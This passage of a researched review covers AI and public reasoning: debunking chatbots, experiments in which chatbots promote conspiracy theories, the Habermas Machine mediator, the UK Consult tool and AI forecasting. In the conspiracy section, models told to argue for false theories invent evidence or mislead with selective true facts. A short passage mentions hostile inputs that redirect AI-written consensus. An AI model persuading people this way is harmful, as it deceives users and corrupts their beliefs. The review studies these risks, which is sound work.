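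*Fact-checking at a crossroads*, a 2026 study based on interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers, found that many welcomed AI's speed but shared this worry. One warned of AI "sounding persuasive and confident even when inaccurate". Fact-checkers could help settle the question by checking a random sample of displayed notes without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each one. If X kept training its models on ratings, they could repeat the check every few months. If helpfulness scores rose while accuracy stayed the same or fell, that would indicate helpfulness hacking.

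## Chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs

A Community Note gives every reader the same few sentences, but people who share a false belief often hold it for different reasons. A chatbot can ask for a person's reasons and answer them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested the best-known example, DebunkBot, on Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory.

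### The DebunkBot experiments

Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a short statement, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received their reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, they rated the statement again. People in the control group had a similar conversation with the model about a neutral topic, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

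In the original results, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, or about 20% of people's initial belief. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. Most people therefore became less sure of their theory but did not give it up.

In the first experiment, belief was no higher ten days or two months after the conversation than right after it. About 14% of participants did not come back, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their old beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

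In 2026, *Science* warned readers about errors in the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the team had applied its rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, compared with the 2,190 believers in the original paper, and still show that belief fell by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

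Conspiracy theories about Jews are a harder test, because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Anti-Defamation League), Rabb, Levontin and colleagues describe a trial with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories. Some participants discussed their theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some talked to it about working from home, and some only read a message calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory.

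The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the message. The message therefore lowered belief by only about 4 points more than the chat about working from home. Participants were unlikely to be just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the message made that answer as obvious as the debunking conversation did.

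About half of the effect remained a month later. The conversation worked less well on people who believed these theories most strongly. It did not improve attitudes towards Jews overall, but among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings of Jews by 7.3 points out of 100 compared with the control group.

### Facts or trust in a machine

DebunkBot might work because of what it tells people, or because they see a machine as a neutral judge. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people and found that the conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), went further in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, reporting that chatbots succeed despite people seeing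 them as AI.

Facts seem to account for most of these chatbots' effect on beliefs. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation and found that most changes made little difference. Rabb and colleagues cite it as evidence that the factual content drives the effect. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had marred the 2020 election. It found that arguments tailored to people's values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information.

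A conversation can do more than a leaflet partly because people believe the same theory for different reasons. In the antisemitism trial, 112 people discussed the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians. Of the claims they made in support of it, 60% were each made by only one person, so no fact sheet could cover them all.

Trust in AI still matters somewhat. In the DebunkBot experiments, belief fell further among people who trusted AI more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had reason to think a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

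### The same chatbot arguing the other way

If chatbots persuade people with facts, they might promote true beliefs more than false ones. This assumes that more evidence supports true claims than false ones, that people respond to evidence, and that whoever runs the chatbot tells it to be honest.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested these assumptions in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to make up evidence.

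The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief by about 14 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by about 12 when it argued against. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. It raised belief by about 12 points and lowered it by about 13. The difference in size between the increase and the decrease was not statistically significant in either experiment.

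Arguing for the truth worked better than arguing against it only in producing the largest changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it.

Every group in the experiments heard an argument, so the comparison between the two directions is more reliable than the size of either effect. The participants were also undecided by design. Someone who firmly rejects a theory might be much harder for a chatbot to convince.

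The fourth experiment compared four leading models of the time with their normal safeguards. These are the results when the researchers told them to argue for the theory:

| | Followed the instruction | Supporting claims that were false | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

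GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite instructions to argue for it, so people came away believing it less. The other three models also lowered belief, by 17 to 25 points, when told to argue against the theory, but their safeguards did little to stop them from misleading people.

Participants did not reliably distrust a chatbot that misled them. In the first two experiments, they thought the chatbot promoting the theory had stronger arguments than the one debunking it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the promoting chatbot. Across all four experiments, however, participants rated the debunking chatbots slightly higher in conversations where the model followed its instructions, so it is unclear which kind people prefer.

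### Undoing the damage

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the chatbot might have used false information. They had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o read the transcript of the first and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction also worked in the second and fourth experiments.

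This shows that the new beliefs were not yet fixed, but the conditions favored the correction. It came immediately, after the researchers had told people about the deception, and from a model that had seen both the earlier conversation and the instructions behind it. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably never get such a correction, and the belief might be harder to change a week later.

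People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in support rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance.

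This suggests that true corrections may spread further than false claims even when both persuade equally well in private, perhaps because people fear looking foolish. But nobody actually posted anything, and a false belief can affect how someone votes or whether they get vaccinated even if they never mention it online.

### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". This instruction did not measurably change how well it debunked conspiracy theories, but made it much worse at promoting them.

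Part of the reason is that in 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not really do so. It often began presenting accurate facts, which led it to argue against the theory instead. Across this 14.8% of conversations, people's belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points.

When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 8 points, 64% of its effect in the second experiment. Averaged over all the conversations, including those where it changed sides, the increase was about 4 points, roughly a third of the increase without the instruction.

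The remaining effect came largely from paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. For example, a chatbot might report that a witness to an assassination changed their story and that officials sealed some of the files. Both statements may be true, but a listener could easily take them as signs of a plot if the chatbot leaves out that such things are common in large investigations. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points in the third experiment and by over 10 points in the first two.

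Checking each claim separately cannot catch this, just as it cannot catch the true but misleading posts that Grok confirms. Someone has to judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion, which takes more knowledge of the subject than checking a date or a quotation.

These results partly support the idea that there is more evidence for true claims. When the chatbot had to stick to the facts, it had less evidence to use in arguing for a conspiracy theory. But true claims lost this advantage when the chatbot could make things up, because people could not tell real evidence from invented evidence during the conversation.

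The advantage may also be smaller for recent events, when little reliable evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. Some Democrats thought the attack was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Talking to an AI reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in the original DebunkBot results. Some people in the comparison group read a fact sheet, which may explain part of the difference. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the AI were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new attack.

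### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

Unlike conspiracy theories, political issues usually have true facts to support both sides. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) examines what makes chatbots persuasive on such issues. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with a model that argued for a set position. After testing an AI's ratings against those of professional fact-checkers, the researchers used it to check 466,769 of the models' claims.

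The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques did worse than this basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than one point. Across models, instructions and training methods, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

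However, the most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When told to focus on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the results for a chatbot that combined the most persuasive methods:

| | Average chatbot | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
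| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind.

The errors do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use made-up information than when they gave it the normal instructions to provide information. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, chatbots that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. In the conspiracy experiments, Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and was at least as persuasive.

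More likely, a model that has to produce 20 or more facts in a few minutes runs out of ones it can state reliably. If so, an honest campaigner could ask for fewer claims and check them, though the chatbot would then be somewhat less persuasive. A campaigner who cared only about winning would have no reason to do this, because people respond to the number of claims and rarely notice which ones are wrong.

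People do respond to evidence, then, but also to anything that looks like evidence. The way a chatbot talks can make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State research in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

### Who writes the instructions

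Whether persuasive chatbots spread truth therefore depends heavily on who instructs them. A company can build a capable model that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories, as GPT-5.2 shows, but the other three models are evidence that companies do not always do so. An owner may also slant a chatbot deliberately, as the section on Grok describes, or unintentionally train it to agree with its users.

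Safeguards on the leading models would not stop someone who uses a different model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then had the chatbot send that reply. With this help, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, moved opinion by about 9 points instead of 6. That made it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

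Companies with the best training methods could gain an even larger advantage. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add 3.2 points. Outsiders can guess how much computing power a company has, but cannot easily see how it trains its models to talk to people.

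AI is also now more persuasive than the best human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions. A group that wants to answer a persuasive chatbot may therefore need its own.

### Whether a chatbot should try to change people's minds

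Critics question the aim itself. PsyPost's *Scientists trained AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories* raises the worry that a chatbot able to argue people out of false beliefs might also argue them out of true ones. The conspiracy experiments nearly confirm this, since a model that can talk people into false theories can presumably talk them out of the accurate account.

Another problem is that DebunkBot's instructions call the user's belief "epistemically fraught" and direct the model to argue against it, whatever it is. In *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), Justin Dollman describes trying the bot on the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which a reasonable person might believe, unlike the idea that the Moon landing was faked. He found the bot evasive and slightly patronising until he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory, when it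 gave its best answer.

The defence of DebunkBot is that it persuades people in a way they could accept. They know they are talking to an AI, they can argue back, and the facts it gives them are almost all true. Few people object when a doctor tries to change a patient's mind by explaining why a vaccine is safe. Rabb and colleagues suggest telling users about the model's goals and instructions, partly because people might otherwise think the chatbot is part of the conspiracy.

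This is a good answer for theories that are clearly false, but openness does not help much if the chatbot has to defend a conclusion that may be wrong. In the third conspiracy experiment, GPT-4o sometimes abandoned the side it was supposed to defend when it had to be accurate, which suggests a better design. A chatbot instructed to follow the evidence, and to say when the user has a point, might persuade fewer people of the official account, but it would be less likely to argue them out of something true.

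### Outside paid surveys

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were paid to take part. They had a reason to finish the conversation, whereas someone who comes across a debunking chatbot online can close the page.

The DebunkBot team also put the chatbot on a public website, which had over 30,000 visitors between September 2024 and January 2025. Dollman found that the vast majority left without finishing a conversation. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain.

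These figures are hard to interpret because there was no control group and the visitors were unusual. About 68% of those who gave their politics leaned towards the Democrats and only 11.5% towards the Republicans, and more of them had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. Some did not believe the theory they entered, and others were probably joking. The most common pattern, in 9% of cases, was complete certainty before and after the conversation. The bot's name and the invitation to "test your beliefs against an AI" may have encouraged people to treat the conversation as a contest.

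Hackenburg and colleagues likewise doubt that people will choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey. Their participants exchanged an average of seven messages with the chatbot when only two were required, so many seem to have found the discussion interesting. But they had already agreed to spend time on a study. The difficulty of getting people to have these conversations also limits chatbots that mislead people, unless someone builds the persuasion into a tool people already use for other things.

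Rabb and colleagues propose building debunking into search engines and social media, or having people believers trust recommend it. Even then, the effect on a population could be small. If one in ten people who were offered a conversation finished it, and their belief dropped by 12 points, the average drop across everyone offered one would be 1.2 points.

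## AI mediators in group deliberation

An AI mediator helps a group find a statement that all its members can accept. It starts without a conclusion, unlike DebunkBot, which is built to move one person towards a conclusion its designers have already chosen. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

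A question such as whether to lower the voting age has no ground truth, so the developers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse. Endorsement is a proxy for common ground, and much of the criticism concerns ways people could endorse a statement without having found it.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Each member of a group, usually of five people, spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph with their opinion and reasons. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates. The system then combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and keeps the winning statement.

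It runs this process several times, and the participants rank the winning statements themselves. They write private critiques of the top-ranked one, and the system uses them to produce revised statements. After a second vote, everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised winner. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

Suppose there are only three candidates: lower the voting age to 16 for all elections (A), lower it for local elections only (B), or keep it at 18 (C). The second model predicts these rankings:

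| Participant | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 5 | B | C | A |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Participants 3, 4 and 5 prefer B to A, and participants 1, 2 and 5 prefer B to C, so B wins both contests 3–2 and becomes the group's statement. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie and B would come last. When no statement beats all the others, the Schulze method compares chains of pairwise wins. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes 16 variations on the same opinions.

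The result depends on the second model predicting participants' preferences correctly. If it wrongly predicted that participant 5 preferred C to B, C would win both its contests 3–2, and the group would get a statement that two of its five members like least.

### What the experiments found

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time, though professional mediators might have done better. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still received stronger endorsements after the researchers adjusted for length.

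Critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original in 64–68% of cases. In a separate experiment, participants also preferred statements that used their critiques to new statements that did not, so they were not simply favouring the most recent statement.

People's own positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. One person joining the larger side adds 40 points, so the average rise of about 8 points is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

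Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But it rose about as much when a human mediator's statement was preferred to the AI's as when the AI's was preferred, so having a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. There was some evidence that the groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, for example, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

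Persuasive chatbots can shift political opinions, so the researchers checked whether slanted statements could explain these movements. They found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the direction its members moved. But every group in the assembly used the AI, and there was no expert testimony. The assembly therefore cannot show whether people would have moved the same way in an ordinary discussion, or with better information.

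### Agreement on vague statements

In the voting-age example, suppose B instead read "The voting age should reflect young people's readiness to vote". If everyone ranked it in the same place as before, it would still win. The voting rule does not distinguish a compromise from wording that each side interprets differently. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may be popular but of low quality. The tool therefore scores quality separately from support.

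The Habermas Machine did not seem to have this problem in small groups. Outside raters found its statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. There is also some evidence that vagueness is a poor way to win support, from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They measure how ambiguous a policy is by asking a varied group of raters whether it permits each of a set of specific cases. If $x$ is the average share of judgements that it does, the disagreement about that case is

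$$d = 4x(1-x),$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly split. The policy's score is the average over all the cases. A rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, for instance, leaves it unclear whether a student may use AI to quiz herself. If 90% of judgements were that she may, this case would score 0.36.

When Dong and colleagues applied the measure to two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. But language models simulated the ratings, and the researchers had compared these with real people's ratings in only one policy area. One of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped create the Habermas Machine.

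Even if vagueness does not usually win support, a system that searches hard enough for statements people will endorse might still find vague ones that succeed. The risk probably grows with the size of the group, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who objects to a specific proposal. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that large groups might get "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

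The researchers suggest having other AI models criticise the statements, and building agreement in layers. A thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every layer, which would be much easier than checking one summary against a thousand opinions. The researchers have yet to show that this works.

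### Minority views lost in summary

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the Habermas Machine ignored minorities. They used a language model to rate how much each opinion and group statement agreed with a proposal, then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 after the critiques.

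This is good evidence that the statements did not simply side with the majority. But the measure captures only a statement's position, so a statement could score well while leaving out why the minority objected. Outside raters saw no difference between the AI and human mediators in whether they included the minority view. People also moved towards the majority in somewhat more rounds (29–32%) than towards the minority (20–26%).

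Larger groups give more cause for concern. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 models summarised 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing their lives. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of such summaries, scored how well a summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who believed they disagreed with most Americans scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. When the researchers instead compared randomly chosen opinions with the rest, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

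The gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models. Individual scores are rough, since the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. Some people who felt they were in a minority had also written that they were unsure, which left less for a summary to represent. But the models also neglected unusual arguments. Opinions that software had picked out as distinctive scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average, and few of these came from people who thought they were in a minority.

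*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of debates favoured early and late speakers over those in the middle, for every model tested except GPT-5. Changing the instructions did not help, but summarising in layers reduced the bias.

Errors can also compound from one layer to the next. If each of the three rounds in the thousand-person plan gave a minority 20% less weight than its size warranted, the final statement would give it only about half the weight it should have ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). If each round instead favoured the minority as much as the revised statements did, it would end up with nearly double the weight it should have.

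Tessler and colleagues reply that their design makes such problems easier to correct. Organisers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, and participants could see the predicted rankings and fix mistakes. Correcting the rankings would especially help people who write in non-standard English, whose preferences a model may predict wrongly. Critics see the same flexibility as a problem. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Palomo Hernández that the training data, the goal and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Whoever runs the system makes these choices, and could also use them to give minorities less weight.

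### Participants who game the process

The experiments provide little evidence about manipulation, because nothing depended on the outcome and participants had no obvious reason to lie, though they might have one in a real dispute.

In the example, participants 3 and 4 want to keep the voting age at 18. Suppose they both pretend to like B least. A now beats B 4–1, B still beats C 3–2, and C still beats A 3–2, so the Schulze method leaves A and C tied. By lying, they replace a certain compromise with a coin toss between their most and least preferred results.

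This would be harder to plan in practice. The first election uses predicted rankings, so people would have to write opinions that led the model to predict the rankings they wanted. People would also gain less by exaggerating than they would if the system added up ratings, since a ranking doesn't record whether someone finds a proposal mildly annoying or catastrophic. But participants rank the later statements directly, and people who use the system repeatedly may learn what works.

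Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere, so insincere opinions could skew its statements. They call for adversarial testing and for ways to detect or discourage insincerity. A participant could also write text that manipulates the model directly. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies how hostile inputs can redirect an AI-written consensus and examines possible defences.

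### Agreement without conversation

Participants in the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, so some critics argue that it produces agreement but not deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes another objection, from Volpe, that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A post on the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* page argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

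Participants seemed fairly satisfied. They mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never felt pushed towards a view. In two-thirds of the rounds, they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. But the researchers did not test whether people came to trust each other or would stand by the agreement later. The people who read one another's opinions without a mediator could not reply to them, so the experiments cannot show that the AI does better than a conversation.

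The developers reply that privacy may make people more honest, because nobody can judge them for their views. A digital process can also include many people who would never take part in a face-to-face meeting. The developers concede that meeting in person may build trust and empathy, and that it is unclear how much an agreement needs these to last. That probably depends on the case, since neighbours who have to share a road afterwards may need to trust each other more than strangers commenting on a national policy do.

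*Habermolt* (2026) goes further in replacing conversation. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up so much of participants' time. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compared groups of AI agents with the human groups they stood in for on a logic puzzle, and found that the agents made people look more united than they were.

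AI voices may be more useful when added to a human discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) gave a tool that spoke for absent groups to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants said it raised perspectives they had not considered, though its comments were sometimes too general.

### AI summaries of public consultations

Governments already use AI to summarise what the public tells them. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its tool Consult reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes. *Consult* (2026), the government's sign-up page, says demand exceeds capacity and the tool will be rolled out fully across government in 2027. According to *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation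 data overload* (Horton, 2026), a similar tool at the Department for Transport cuts the work from months to hours.

The most detailed test comes from the team that built Consult. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a live Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers divided the responses among themselves and corrected the themes Consult had assigned, leaving the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Consult's F1 score, which falls when a tool misses themes or adds wrong ones, was 0.76 out of 1, close to the 0.81 that two human reviewers had scored against each other in an earlier evaluation.

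The comparison may overstate how well Consult performs, because the reviewers saw its answers before deciding and typically spent 23 seconds on each response. Automation bias could have led them to accept themes they would not have chosen themselves. A fairer test would have reviewers assign themes before seeing Consult's answers.

Even so, the reviewers found some distortions. These are the two most common themes for one of the questions:

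| | Consult's count | Reviewers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Theme A | 318 | 250 |
| Theme B | 277 | 329 |

Consult counted theme A 27% more often than the reviewers did and theme B 16% less often, which reversed their order. Most themes moved about one place or less in the ranking, but in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. A minister who read only the ranking could be misled about that theme.

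Consult was worst at handling points that were not on its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No Reason Given". Consult had recorded these people as giving no reason when, in the reviewer's judgement, they had given one that the list did not cover. This is a serious failing because consultations exist partly to tell officials things they had not thought of.

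The reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake or used it to label negative comments. They also noticed later that most of the missing points had appeared in a longer list of themes that Consult produced before condensing it. Keeping more of that list might solve much of the problem.

Consult also sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for around £240. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match a group. If agreement means choosing the same themes, Consult could match at most one group in the 45% of cases where the groups differed. It must therefore have matched both groups in between 38% and 55% of all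 cases, which puts its average agreement with a single group between about 60% and 69%. That is still higher than 55%, but by much less than the 83% figure suggests.

An official could catch more of these errors if every finding led back to the original words. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system meant to do this. Its developers used it on 4,325 responses to an EU consultation about online consumer protection.

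### The case for deliberation at scale

The best argument for these tools is that the alternatives also leave people out. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members. Public meetings favour people with free time and confidence. Open consultations attract many more people, but participants mostly don't address each other's points, and officials struggle to make sense of the results. AI could translate, summarise and moderate for thousands of people at little extra cost per person. The paper cites an experiment in which AI-suggested rewording improved political conversations without changing participants' policy views.

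Enríquez and colleagues want AI to preserve people's freedom to decide, encourage respect, give everyone an equal voice, and support citizens without replacing them. Their safeguards include having people check what the AI writes, offering several options instead of a single recommendation, and making AI help optional. They would also avoid involving language models directly in formal decisions.

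They usefully distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates a consensus statement, and they consider the second riskier. The Habermas Machine is the riskier kind, although participants can rank and criticise what it writes. Consult generates themes rather than agreement, but officials may treat its counts as a measure of public opinion.

The paper concedes that parts of this approach have been shown to work in carefully designed settings, but not yet reliably across real deployments. The case is strongest for consultations, where the realistic alternative is a delay of months or a list of themes based on a sample of responses. It is weaker for agreements that people will have to live with, because nobody has checked whether those who endorse an AI's statement understand it the same way. Organisers could adapt Dong and colleagues' method to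 find out. After a group had agreed on a statement, they could ask each member separately what it would permit in a dozen specific cases. If the answers differed widely, the group would know it still had something to discuss.

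## AI forecasting, where answers can be scored

Anyone can check whether a company filed for a stock market listing by March. After a few hundred such questions, a forecaster has a track record. Most tutors, advisers and mediators lack one, partly because nobody can look up an outcome such as whether a group has really found common ground.

Reputation is a poor substitute for a track record. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

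### How an AI forecaster works

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. Its own bots use a simple method. A news service supplies articles about the question, and a language model receives a summary of them along with the exact rules for deciding the answer. Before giving a probability, the model writes down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each outcome. Metaculus instructs the model to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

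Stronger bots do more research and combine more forecasts. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, runs several kinds of search in parallel and combines the results of multiple runs. Cassi, another leading system, breaks a question into sub-questions and filters what it finds by relevance and age. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

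Combining runs helps because a model may answer differently each time. If five runs give 55%, 60%, 62%, 70% and 95%, the median is 62%, and the stray 95% has little effect on it.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. If $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

and lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

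Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$, where lower is better. Saying 100% would give 0.30 on average, and saying 50% would give 0.25. A bot therefore gains nothing by claiming more confidence than it has, whereas a chatbot can gain by guessing on a test that treats a wrong answer the same as "I don't know".

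The Brier score also rewards knowledge that calibration alone can miss. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated, but its average score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

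Both scores are tiny because "no" is easy to predict for almost every cardinal. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, so a fair contest between people and bots has to use the same questions for both.

### Level with the best people

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In the previous Cup, people came first and second and an AI came third.

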